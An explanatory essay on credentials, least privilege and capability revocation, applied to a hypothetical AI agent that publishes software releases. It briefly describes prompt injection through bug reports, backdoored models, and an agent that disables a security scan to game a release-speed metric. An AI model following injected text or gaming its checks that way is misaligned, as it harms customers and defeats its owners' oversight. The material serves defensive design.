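# Valid credentials in the hands of compromised principals: revocation, attestation and least privilege, from operating systems to AI agents

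## What does a valid credential prove, and what does it leave open?

A credential is data, such as a password, cryptographic key, access token or certificate, that someone presents to a computer so that it will accept a request. Whoever or whatever makes the request is called a principal, which can be a person, a running program, an online service or an AI agent. The computer opens a file or publishes a document for a principal once software has checked that the credential is genuine, has not expired and covers the operation.

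Checking a credential shows that a request carries authority, but very little about the state of the principal behind it. A compromised principal holds valid credentials but no longer acts as the grantor intended, because of theft, takeover, error or aims of its own. The problem is about as old as shared computers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of remotely accessed systems is that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user".

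AI agents raise the same problem in a new form. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, choosing its own steps toward a goal. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines one as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". It adds that organisations can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight. Rules for identifying agents and authorising what they do are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February, suggests a project to demonstrate how identity standards could apply to agents.

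### An agent with three keys

A software company might have an AI agent handle its releases. The agent reads bug reports and email, edits code in the company's repository, builds a package, uploads it to a package registry (a public store from which other people's computers download software) and writes to customers. It holds three credentials, for the repository, the registry and the email account. The company has passed part of its own authority to the agent, which security engineers call delegation, and each credential is a delegated key.

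The registry key only lets the release agent upload new versions of one package. But customers' machines may install new versions automatically and run whatever code they contain. A principal's permission is what it may do directly, which here is uploading a package. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including through others, which for the release agent could include running code inside a bank.

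### What the check consists of

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. The guard checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows.

Suppose the registry uses OAuth, a family of standards for giving one application limited access to an account at another service. The visitor then presents an access token, a short signed message from an authorization server, the service that decides who gets access to what. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, specifies how the receiving server must check one common kind of token. The server confirms that the token is of the right type, that the issuer's name is the one it expects, that the token lists the server as an intended audience, that the signature is valid under the issuer's keys, and that the token has not expired, with a few minutes' leeway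 for clocks that disagree. If any check fails, the server answers that the token is invalid.

The server next considers the token's scope, which is the list of operations the token covers. It should weigh the scope together with "any other contextual information available", but the standard doesn't specify how. A registry may check whether a release at four in the morning looks unusual for this customer, but the token contains nothing that would help it decide.

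If a person approved the access, one field in the token identifies that person and another identifies the application that asked for it. The registry can therefore determine that a request comes in the name of the head of engineering, through the release agent. However, the authorization server wrote both names when it issued the token, so they stay the same no matter who presents it.

Expiry limits the damage, but sometimes not by much. The sample token in the standard, which is an illustration rather than a recommendation, expires about 245 days after it is issued. Someone who copied such a token on its first day could use it for eight months if nobody noticed. The exposure window is the time during which a compromised principal's credentials still work, and much of the engineering in this field aims to shorten it.

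### Lists and capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder divide protection systems into those in which a guard checks a list and those in which it accepts a ticket. The list, called an access control list, records which principals may use a resource and what kinds of access each has. The ticket, in the form operating systems use, is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it.

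Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system. Henry Levy describes the design in *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of a 1984 book on capability-based computers. Every process (a running program) has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a stretch of memory or a directory, and records the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. To request an object, the process gives the capability's position in the list. Only the operating system can write to the list, so a program cannot make up a capability it was never given.

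Dennis and Van Horn also described how a process can start a subordinate with an empty capability list and copy capabilities into that list, setting the access rights for each. The process can copy only capabilities it holds, so the subordinate never receives more authority than the process had. Narrowing authority as it is passed on is called attenuation. One use they had in mind was debugging, where a programmer could run a new procedure in a confined environment so that a mistake would not destroy anything else.

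*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares capabilities with lists of permitted users. It starts with a table of three users and three files on a Unix system: the list of accounts, a file in a user's home directory and the message of the day.

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

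Each column of the access matrix is an access control list. The one for the home-directory file gives Alice and Carol the right to write. Each row is a list of capabilities. Bob's has two entries, for reading the account list and for reading the message of the day. The matrix contains the same information whether it is divided by column or by row, and many people have concluded that the two designs are equivalent.

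Miller and colleagues call this a myth, because a static table leaves out how requests use it and how it changes. One difference is how a request names a file. With access control lists, Bob can name the home-directory file even though he has no right to it, so the system must look him up and refuse. In the capability systems that Miller and colleagues defend, the reference Bob would need to name the file is itself the right to use it, so without that right he can't name the file at all. Levy's opening chapter, *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, gives an example in which a program writes a record to a file by passing the file's capability along with the text. The capability both identifies the file and shows that the program may write to it.

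The other difference matters more for agents. An access control list has to name its subjects, and administrators prefer subjects they can keep track of, so in practice the lists name user accounts. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access control list system that treated individual running programs as separate subjects, while capability systems routinely did. They concede that Butler Lampson's original account of the table allowed for it, so their complaint is about practice. If the release agent runs under an engineer's account, everything it does gets the engineer's full rights. Those rights are called ambient authority because they apply without the agent specifying which one it is using. For example, the ordinary Unix call for opening a file takes a file name but no credential, and it succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under.

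An internet access token resembles a capability, and engineers sometimes call it one, but it lacks an important protection. Most capability operating systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program cannot print one out and can pass one only to a program it can already reach. A token is a string of characters that anyone who holds it can paste into an email. Unless the server requires something more, the token is a bearer credential, which works for whoever presents it. Saltzer and Schroeder write that the guard in a ticket system "does not know or care" how the visitor got the ticket.

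### Four histories of one request

Suppose the registry receives a request to publish version 4.2 of the company's package. The token is genuine, has not expired, and permits publishing, but the package contains a back door. This could have happened in at least four ways, and the registry's check gives the same result for all of them.

A thief may have sent the request with a copied token. Tokens leak through faulty servers, flaws in encryption software and carelessness. Proof of possession defends against this by checking that the presenter also controls a secret key bound to the credential. Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify a version for OAuth in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The client generates a pair of public and private keys, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client sends a new signature, made with the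 private key, that covers the request's type and address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The registry verifies the signature and confirms that it was made with the private key that matches the token's public key. A thief who has the token but not the private key cannot use the token.

The request may instead have come from the agent's own machine while an attacker controlled it. Proof of possession does little here, since the attacker can make the machine sign whatever is needed. Fett and colleagues describe this problem in applications that run in a web browser, where hostile code inside the application can also use the signing key. They say there is most likely no feasible defence at that level except keeping the code out, and they declare the threat out of scope. Such code can even sign proofs with future dates and export them for later use, unless the server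 requires each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server chooses. A more promising defence is attestation, signed evidence about what hardware and software a principal is running, which may reveal that someone has replaced the program.

An agent can also be misled while running the correct software on a healthy machine. Suppose someone writes in a bug report that whoever prepares the next release should add a certain line to the build script, and the agent adds it. This is prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads changes what the agent does. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Older programs have a related weakness, the "confused deputy", in which an outsider steers a program into misusing its own rights. In the bug report case, the signature would be the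 agent's own and attestation would show the correct software. The relevant defences concern what the agent reads and what it can do afterwards. NIST mentions one newer approach, instruction hierarchy, in which the model is trained to give its operator's instructions more weight than text it comes across.

In the last case, the agent itself pursued an aim that the company did not intend, and no outsider did anything during the release. Perhaps the company judged the agent by how fast releases went out, and it learned to switch off the security scan that would have caught the back door in a borrowed piece of code. NIST lists this risk separately, as uncompromised models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives"; specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. Organisations have long used second signatures and audits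 to guard against the human equivalent, a dishonest or misguided employee. Checking the credential and the signature that goes with it will not help. The proof that Fett and colleagues specify covers the request's type and address but not its contents, so it verifies whether the package is poisoned or clean.

These cases are not sharply distinct. NIST has a further category for models with back doors planted before the company installed them. A back door resembles a takeover, except that no attacker needs to be present when the model misbehaves, and attestation would still match the installed model if the company had approved the tampered version. One case can also lead to another. An injected instruction might get the agent to mail its registry key to a stranger, and the company would then have a theft to deal with as well.

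The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. The usual first response is to cancel the key and issue a new one, which solves the problem after a simple theft. But if an attacker controls the agent's machine, the attacker gets the new key too. An agent that followed instructions in a bug report will encounter the same report again and can follow them again, and an agent with an unintended aim will use the new key to pursue it.

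### What an owner can do without knowing the cause

Some defences help regardless of the agent's history. The company can limit what the agent may do before anything goes wrong by following the principle of least privilege, which gives each principal only the access its job requires. NIST reports that organisations already apply this principle to agents. But it can't prevent a release agent from publishing a bad release, because the agent's job requires permission to publish and a bad release needs no more permission than a good one.

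Revocation ends a credential's access before it would have expired. It works against both thieves and misbehaving agents, provided that somebody notices in time and the cancellation reaches every server that would otherwise accept the credential. Miller and colleagues reject the common claim that capabilities make revocation impossible. When nobody can tell which holder is compromised, the owner can require several holders to agree before anything happens, so that one compromised credential is not enough. The owner can also ask a holder for evidence of the code it is running. Engineers developed all of these methods for people and conventional programs, so an owner who gives credentials to a language model has to adapt the methods to a holder that may take instructions from an email it reads.

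## How can damage be limited before a compromise is noticed?

Granting a key no more access than the job requires limits the damage from a compromise even if nobody detects it or knows its cause. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle of least privilege in 1975. The limit applies from the first day, whereas cancelling the key helps only after somebody decides to do so, which may be weeks or months after the compromise.

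An owner has to know how high the cap on damage is to rely on it. A company that only reads the list of its agent's credentials will usually underestimate the cap.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), explain the error with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the list of accounts on a Unix machine, but Bob doesn't. If Alice may send Bob messages, she can send him a copy. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file through Alice, even though he lacks permission to read it directly. His authority depends on both the permissions and Alice's behavior. Miller and Shapiro note that it is unclear whether the 1975 principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

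The least authority a program needs also depends on how it refers to resources. When a Unix user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt` to copy a file, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes the two names to `cp`, which then has to open the files itself. Because the user could have typed any names, even under least privilege `cp` needs the right to read and write every file that the user can.

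In the second, the user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. The shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to open files that only the receiving process can use. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` also runs with the user's full rights, as ambient authority, but an operating system could take those rights away and the copy would still succeed, because `cat` needs only the two descriptors.

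### What the release agent can reach

Miller and Shapiro state a rule for capability systems, "only connectivity begets connectivity", which means that all access derives from earlier access. An owner can therefore draw an arrow from each program to every program or resource it may use, then follow the arrows to see what each program could reach.

To calculate an agent's authority, the owner starts with the agent's direct rights, a set A₀. For any set of rights A, let F(A) be everything that the services within reach will do for someone who holds A. The owner then computes Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ F(Aₙ) repeatedly until the set stops growing. The final set is the agent's authority.

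The release agent's three keys let it change the repository, upload versions of the package that customers' machines will run, and use the mailbox at the company's releases address. Suppose also that a build server runs the repository's build script after every change and, for testing, can read a database with copies of real customer records. If someone reports a lost upload key, the registry emails a recovery link to the releases address.

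In the first round, the agent can use the repository to get the customer records, by adding a line to the build script that copies them out. It can use the registry to run code on customers' machines. It can also use the mailbox to get a replacement upload key, which adds nothing while the agent still has the original. The second round adds whatever the package can access on those machines, which may be a lot inside a bank.

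Now the company takes the upload key away from the agent and has an employee publish releases instead. The agent can still request a recovery link, read it in the mailbox and get a new key. It has lost a permission but none of its authority, because it can still reach the customers with an extra step.

| Effect | All three rights | Upload key removed | Upload key removed, recovery address changed |
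|---|---|---|---|
| Change the source code | directly | directly | directly |
| Read customer records | round 1 | round 1 | round 1 |
| Upload a version | directly | round 1 | only through the employee |
| Run code on customers' machines | round 1 | round 2 | only through the employee |

Sending the recovery link to a mailbox that the agent cannot read closes that route. The last column then depends on what the employee does. An employee who publishes whatever is in the repository carries out the agent's requests just as the services do, so the agent can reach customers by committing code and waiting for the employee to publish it. The customer records need a separate remedy, because the right that exposes them belongs to the build server and was never among the agent's credentials. Filling the test database with invented records would protect them.

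Because an owner often doesn't know exactly what a service will do, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a bound that uses only the arrangement of permissions from a tighter one that also uses knowledge of how some programs behave. Suppose the build server also holds the key to the company's website, but runs build scripts in a compartment that cannot reach the key. Under the first bound, the website may be within the scripts' reach; the second excludes it, and is correct as long as the compartment keeps the scripts from the key. Miller and Shapiro advise using the pessimistic bound for potential adversaries and reasoning about behaviour only for programs whose workings one has some confidence in. By that standard, if a second AI agent answers the release agent's mail, the owner should assume that the second agent will do anything it has permission to do.

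A 1976 paper by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that one can design rules under which it is undecidable whether a right will spread to a given program. Researchers have shown that the question is decidable for at least three actual protection systems. Some readers concluded from the paper that the question can never be decided, which Miller and Shapiro call a misreading.

### The compiler and the billing file

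Programs can also do damage by mixing up rights they hold from different sources. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also changed the compiler to write statistics on language feature use to STAT, a file in the same directory. Customers had no right to write there, so the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the license covered the whole directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing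 records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a flaw in each. The compiler can't refuse names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse SYSX, because somebody with proper access might want output in it, and the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. A check for BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed and require someone to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the staff granted the licence. To foresee the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

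Tymshare's eventual fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", specifying whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. This was enough for the compiler, but some applications needed to switch between more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

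Under a capability design, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer passes the compiler another for the debugging output. The customer can't pass a capability for the billing file because they don't have one. The compiler writes each kind of output through the capability it received for that purpose, without using file names. Whoever chooses a file also supplies the right to use it, which is the same advantage `cat` has over `cp`.

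Removing ambient authority prevents one kind of confusion. According to Miller and colleagues, it makes it possible to build a deputy that nobody can confuse, but doesn't guarantee it. A program that receives several capabilities and tries them all for every operation is about as easy to mislead as Tymshare's compiler. The program has to keep track of what each capability is for, and the operating system can't make it choose well among those it rightly holds.

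Much of the trouble with AI agents is of this remaining kind. Suppose a bug report asks the release agent to attach the server's configuration file to its reply, to help reproduce a fault, and the file contains passwords. The stranger who wrote the report passed no capability, but the agent already holds capabilities for the file and the mailbox, and working out which file people mean is part of its job. When it matches the stranger's words to one of its own capabilities, the name of the file and the right to read it again come from different parties. This matching happens inside the model, where the operating system has no check. The capability design still prevents any wording from getting the agent to a file unless the agent or a service it can reach holds a capability for that file.

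### Can capabilities be kept from spreading?

That assurance holds only if capabilities stay roughly where the owner put them, and for years some researchers argued that they can't be kept there. Miller and colleagues trace the argument to a 1984 paper by Boebert. He considers a system with two levels of secrecy, in which programs may read at or below their own level and write at or above it. Alice works at the low level and holds a capability to write to the low memory. She stores the capability there, as though it were data. Bob, at the high level, may read the low memory, so he takes the capability and uses it to write secrets there. In a 1997 paper on Java, Wallach and three co-authors generalised the worry. They argued that if any two programs that can exchange references can share capabilities without the system's involvement, the owner has to trust every program that holds one, and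 there may be no limit to how many do.

Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's attack works only in a system where capabilities can go wherever data can. Nearly all capability systems keep the two apart, so an owner can let Bob read data from the low memory without letting him read capabilities from it. And if no chain of references connects two groups of programs, the programs in either group can't create one by cooperating among themselves. Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's result holds for systems that can't distinguish a capability from a string of bits. The release agent's access tokens are strings of bits, so the result applies to them.

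The harder version of the problem, which Lampson posed in 1973, is to run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking it. The KeyKOS operating system solved much of this problem with what its designers called factories. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues) describes the system as in production use since 1983. Hardy's 1986 patent, *Computer security system*, explains that a builder installs a program in a factory and seals it, keeping only a key for requesting copies. Anyone with such a key can have the factory set up a fresh copy of the program in its own compartment. Under the patent's claims, the requester can also have the kernel, the core of the operating system, check whether the factory contains any keys through which data could get out. If it contains none, the new copy can reach only what the requester gives it. The builder's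 code also stays private.

Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator from a manufacturer one doesn't trust. The sums may be wrong, but the calculator has no wires connecting it to anything else. They leave aside covert channels, such as a program signalling by varying how long it takes to answer. They also require the customer to start the program from code, because a customer who connects to a service that is already running can't tell what else it is connected to. A company that rents a language model over the internet also can't tell what else the model is connected to, but it can still confine the tools the model uses.

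### Dividing existing programs

Few companies are going to move to KeyKOS, but *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) showed that splitting a program in two can limit the damage on ordinary Unix. The program was OpenSSH, which lets people log in to remote computers. Its server process kept superuser privileges, meaning full control of the machine, for as long as a connection lasted, because it had to check passwords, sign with the machine's private key and open terminals. An attacker who exploited a single bug could therefore take over the whole machine. Restrictions imposed from outside the program were of limited use because they couldn't depend on whether the user had logged in yet.

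In the new design, an unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. Before login it runs under an otherwise unused account, with an empty directory as its entire file system. A parent process, the monitor, keeps the privileges and carries out a short list of operations on request. The child never receives the private key. It sends the monitor the data to be signed and gets a signature back. The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, each only once, and it shuts down if it receives an invalid request.

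Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000 to split it into privileged and unprivileged processes. Two thirds of the code, counting libraries, then ran without special privilege. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the measurement error. They estimate that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, but this assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code, which may well be false. The record of past bugs is better evidence. The split contains all five of the past holes they examine, each of which had let attackers become superuser. One was in a borrowed compression library, where no audit of OpenSSH's own code would have found it. The split protects less once a user has logged in, because the child process then has all of that user's rights, and so does anyone who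 takes it over. OpenSSH later made the separation mandatory.

*Capsicum* (2010), by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, added support for this kind of division to FreeBSD, a Unix operating system. A program that enters "capability mode" can no longer open files or contact other processes by their system-wide names. It can use only the file descriptors it already holds or later receives, and the programmer can restrict each of them using about sixty separate rights. Neither the program nor any process it starts can leave the mode.

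The work this took varied greatly between programs. The network traffic viewer tcpdump, which has a long history of security holes, opens what it needs and then runs in a loop, so the team added two lines just before the loop. An inspection then showed that the program could still read the user's keystrokes, and a few more lines stopped that. The compression tool gzip needed 409 extra lines, about 16 per cent of its size, because the risky code had to move into a separate process. Each run then took 2.37 milliseconds longer, regardless of file size.

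Watson and colleagues found that the first version of the new gzip was faster than the original because the compression level chosen by the user never reached the new process. The compiler had given no warning. Google's Chromium browser, with over four million lines of code, needed only about 100 more, though Google had already divided it into processes. Chromium's Windows sandbox, a restricted environment for the code that displays web pages, took 22,350 lines and still let that code access network connections and some USB sticks.

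### Forecasting what a task needs

The two-line change also stopped tcpdump from looking up the names of machines. The library code for lookups opens a configuration file only when it first needs one, and by then the program had given up the right to open files. The team fixed this by sending lookups through a separate local service. They were operating system researchers working on a small, familiar program, and they still missed one of its needs. Least privilege always requires predicting what a program will need, and for most tasks the person making the prediction knows less than these researchers did.

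There is a reasonable case for coarse grants, because a grant that is too narrow stops legitimate work immediately, while one that is too broad does harm only if something else goes wrong. Hardy recalls that every added restriction on opening files broke programs that had been working properly. Watson and colleagues found that SELinux, a Linux security system, allows very detailed rules, but in practice people write broad ones because detailed rules are hard to write and maintain. For example, the standard Chromium policy in Fedora Linux let sandboxed processes read every file in the main configuration directory. Watson and colleagues also call the difficulty of programming with narrow grants the single largest problem with their own system.

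It is even harder to forecast which rights an AI agent will need. gzip does much the same thing every time it runs, but an agent that has to repair a failed build can't list in advance the files it will need. The company probably chose an agent so that nobody would have to spell out the steps. If the agent lacks a right it needs halfway through a release, some customers may be left with mismatched versions. An engineer called at night to fix the problem will be tempted to grant the agent every right.

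Broad grants also get in the way of what people want to do. Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, notes that users often need to share a single contact or hand over the management of one calendar, which traditional Unix privileges don't express. A system can sometimes avoid predicting which rights a program will need by granting a right at the moment of use. In a design called a powerbox, the window for choosing a file runs with the user's full rights, and the application receives only the file the user picks. The user would have picked a file anyway, so the grant requires no extra effort. This works less well for an agent meant to make such choices for the user. Its owner can grant rights task by task, but somebody still has to work out which rights each task requires.

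A bad forecast does more harm for some rights than for others, and the reachability calculation helps identify which. The company could let the release agent read all of its public source code and documentation without much thought, since this adds almost nothing to what the agent can bring about. Access to the mailbox needs far more care, because the agent could use it to get a new upload key and, with that key, reach the customers' machines.

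## How does an operating system take back a capability?

Even if the company sets sensible limits on its release agent, it may later need to take a right away because the agent has begun following strangers' instructions or its job has changed. Within a single machine, the right is a capability that the operating system keeps. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, studied how to withdraw one. Redell's setting was a "computer utility" that would sell storage and processing to the public, as other utilities sell electricity. Customers' programs would rent files to each other and sublet them, and an owner would need to cut off a renter who stopped paying.

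Capabilities suit such a market because a program that holds one can copy it and pass it on without asking anyone. This also makes them hard to withdraw, because the owner can't see where the copies go. Suppose a program called Alice gives another program, Bob, a capability to read and write a file, and Bob's access must later be limited to reading. Sending Bob a read-only capability doesn't help, because Bob can keep the original as well. Redell concludes that with plain copying, Alice can never take back access it has granted.

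### Hunting for copies

Alice could try to find and delete Bob's copies. She would need the right to inspect and change his memory, so Bob would have to trust her completely. She would also have to stop him from running during the search, or he could move a capability from a place she hadn't searched yet to one she had. Any copies he had already given to other programs would survive. Redell considers marking a capability as uncopyable, but programs pass capabilities to one another by copying them, so Bob could do little with it.

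The operating system could instead stop all other work and search every program's memory for the capabilities that the file's owner wants to revoke. If the owner wants to revoke everyone's access, it takes less work to give the file a new identifier, because every existing capability then refers to an identifier that no longer exists.

Cutting off only Bob is harder. Bob may have passed a copy of the capability to a program called Ted, which also got a copy from a program that Alice still trusts. Ted should lose the copy that came from Bob and keep the other one. To do that with a list of names, Alice would need an unreasonable amount of information about the internals of other programs.

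### Are capabilities irrevocable?

Chander, Dean and Mitchell held in a 2001 paper, quoted by Miller and colleagues, that when capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The argument's premises are that only Bob can remove a capability he holds, and that the capability alone is enough to give him access. It seems to follow that nobody else can end his access.

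Miller and colleagues accept both premises for the systems they defend, but not the conclusion. Alice can choose what Bob's capability leads to. Suppose she holds a capability for Carol, a program that stores files, and wants to lend Bob access:

1. Alice creates a pair of small programs, F and R. F forwards every message it receives to R, and R forwards it to Carol.
2. She gives Bob a capability for F and keeps the one for R.
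3. Bob sends messages to F just as he would to Carol, and gets the same answers.
4. To end the arrangement, Alice tells R to stop. R drops its reference to Carol, and Bob's capability for F becomes useless.

If Bob has shared his access with Ted, Ted loses it too, even if Alice doesn't know that Ted exists. Bob never had a capability for Carol, so he could only give Ted F, and Ted's messages stop at R along with Bob's.

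Strictly speaking, Alice hasn't revoked a capability, because Bob still holds F. Miller and colleagues concede that the myth is true to that extent. They suspect that people missed the solution because they thought of capabilities as door keys. A door can't hold keys, so it can't open another door for Bob when he asks. In most real capability systems, though, a resource can hold capabilities, which is all that F and R need. Miller and Shapiro make a related complaint about the formal "proofs" that capability systems can't revoke access. The proofs covered only how a system might rearrange permissions, and left out what an intermediary program could be written to do.

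### Making the detour cheaper

The idea predates the 2001 paper's claim that revocation is infeasible by 27 years. Redell called the program in the middle a caretaker and worried about its overhead. If Bob is reading single words from memory, calling the caretaker for each word may take far longer than the read itself. Bob's code also has to change, because it now receives a capability for a program instead of one for memory.

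Redell's more efficient version replaces the caretaker with a link, a small piece of memory that holds only Alice's capability for the file. Bob receives an "indirect" capability for the link. Whenever he uses it, the operating system follows the link to the file, but it never lets him read the link itself, because he could then copy Alice's capability. If Bob lends the file to Ted, he can add his own link, and Ted gets only the rights that every link in the chain allows. For example, if Alice's link allows reading and writing but Bob's allows only reading, Ted can only read. Alice can later remove just the write permission from her link, or all permissions, and Bob can cut off Ted without involving her.

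Links still slow down each access and add many small objects to the machine. According to Miller and colleagues, KeyKOS and EROS, a later system based on it, both cache where a chain leads so that later accesses can go straight there. The system must then discard the cached destination whenever somebody changes a link.

### What comes back through a forwarder

A forwarder controls only the messages that go through it. Suppose Carol is a directory, and Bob requests a file from it. The reply contains a capability for the file. If F and R pass that capability along unchanged, Bob can access the file directly, even after Alice cuts his access to the directory.

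A membrane prevents this by wrapping every capability that crosses it. When Carol's reply arrives, the membrane keeps the capability for the file and gives Bob a new forwarder, controlled by the same switch as the first. If Bob uses that forwarder to obtain another capability, the membrane wraps that too. It also wraps any capability Bob sends Carol so that she can call him back, because she could otherwise use the original to send him unwrapped capabilities. Alice can then revoke everything Bob obtained through the membrane with one command, however many steps it took him to obtain it.

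EROS uses a similar arrangement. According to lecture notes from UNSW's *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002), a reference monitor, a trusted program that checks what passes between others, handles transfers of capabilities and inserts forwarding objects. KeyKOS used wrapping to solve a different problem. A program with read-only access to the top of a tree of objects could fetch a key with full access to an object lower down and change that object. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes "sense keys", which weaken every key fetched through them, so the holder can read the whole tree but not change it.

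A membrane has to detect every capability in a message, so it would miss the release agent's access tokens, which look like any other text. If Carol's reply includes a file that contains a token, the token passes through unwrapped.

### Hydra's aliases

Hydra, an operating system from Carnegie Mellon University, had its own variant of Redell's scheme. In *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, Cohen and Jefferson describe an "alias" that sits between a capability and its object. Anyone who holds the alias with a special right can break its link to the object. Restoring the link also requires a capability for the original object. Cohen and Jefferson imagined using this to make sensitive data available only from nine to five on weekdays. They left out the option of revoking only some rights, partly because they thought a user who carelessly granted write access would probably not have thought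 to use an alias either.

If someone revokes a capability by breaking an alias's link while a procedure is halfway through updating a file, the procedure may leave the file in an inconsistent state. Hydra therefore gives such procedures a direct capability that bypasses the alias, and the revocation takes effect only when they finish. The person revoking can't find out when that is. An untrustworthy set of procedures could also share the direct capability with ordinary users, who would then be immune to revocation.

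Cohen and Jefferson wrote that the aliases were unfinished. It is unclear whether anyone ever relied on them, because *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, another chapter of Levy's 1984 book, covers several machines including Hydra and finds that only IBM's System/38 had attempted revocation. Some System/38 capabilities contained no rights. The machine looked the rights up each time in a profile that the object's owner could edit. This made revocation simple, but it added a lookup and brought back something like an access control list. Programs also couldn't always share these capabilities, because what one allowed depended on who was using it. Levy explains that designers generally had little interest in revocation because they didn't want the overhead or, more likely, weren't very worried about capabilities spreading.

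### Version numbers

KeyKOS and EROS can also void every capability for an object at once, without a search. Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, explains that in EROS every object and most capabilities carry a version number, and the system accepts a capability only if its number matches the object's. When someone rescinds an object at version 7, for example, the system raises the object's number to 8. The existing capabilities for it still carry 7, so they are all void, including forgotten copies.

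The numbers must not repeat, or an old capability could become valid again. A system that raised a 16-bit number every five minutes would use up all 65,536 values in about seven and a half months. A 24-bit number raised once a minute would last almost 32 years.

EROS uses a similar count to make some capabilities expire after one use. When one program calls another, the system creates a capability for sending back the answer, which becomes void once the answer is sent. The called program therefore can't keep the capability and use it to interrupt the caller later.

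In KeyKOS, whoever controls an object's storage can cancel the keys (capabilities) to it. Programs get memory from a "bank" and can return it, which cancels every key to that memory. An order to the bank can also reclaim all the memory it has given out. This would be convenient for shutting down a compromised program that got all its storage from one bank. For other purposes it removes too much, because honest users also lose access and the data is lost. An owner who wants to keep using the data has to copy it to a new object beforehand and then hand out new keys.

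### Family trees

Redell's final design was a tree. The first capability for an object is the root, and a copy of any capability can be its child. Revoking rights from a capability removes them from all its descendants, so no capability ever has a right that its ancestors lack. But a program sometimes copies a capability only to move it, and a child would be a poor replacement because it couldn't revoke its former siblings. Redell therefore provided one operation that makes a child and another that makes an equal. The giver has to choose at the outset, and Redell advised making a child if there was any doubt about the recipient.

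seL4, a small operating system kernel, uses a tree of this kind today. Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, call it the capability derivation tree. The kernel records which capability each new one came from, and the revoke operation deletes all the descendants of a given capability while leaving that capability in place. In seL4, then, it isn't true that only Bob can remove what Bob holds. The kernel removes it for anyone who has the right ancestor. Bob's capability leads straight to the object, so he pays nothing for a detour when he uses it. The cost comes in keeping the tree up to date and in working through the descendants when somebody revokes them, which takes longer the more there are.

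KasperskyOS, a commercial system, does the last step differently. It calls capabilities handles, and a program may revoke the descendants of any handle it owns, according to *Revoking handles*, a page of Kaspersky's developer documentation. The revoked handles stay where they are, but every function that receives one returns an error.

### Sweeping memory

CHERI, a set of processor extensions, turns individual pointers into capabilities. A pointer is the address a program uses to find data in memory, and a CHERI pointer also records the limits of the memory it may access. The usual reason to revoke one is that the program has finished with the memory it points to. If an old pointer survives, the program may later use it to access new data stored there, an error that attackers exploit. *PoisonCap* (2026) explains that copies of the pointer may be scattered throughout memory when the program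 frees the area.

CHERI has no central table of pointers, which saves a lookup on every ordinary access. So it does what Redell thought impractical and searches for the copies. The hardware helps by marking each genuine capability with a tag, so the search can't mistake an ordinary number for a pointer. The system also saves up the work:

1. When a program frees some memory, the allocator (the code that hands out memory) puts it in quarantine and marks it on a map.
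2. Once the quarantine reaches a set share of the heap, the pool from which programs draw memory, the allocator asks for a sweep. *CHERI-D* (2026) gives 25 per cent as typical.
3. The system goes through the places where pointers may be, which *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists as registers, stack, heap, global data and kernel memory. It clears the tag of every capability that points into quarantine, which makes it unusable.
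4. The allocator can then reuse the memory.

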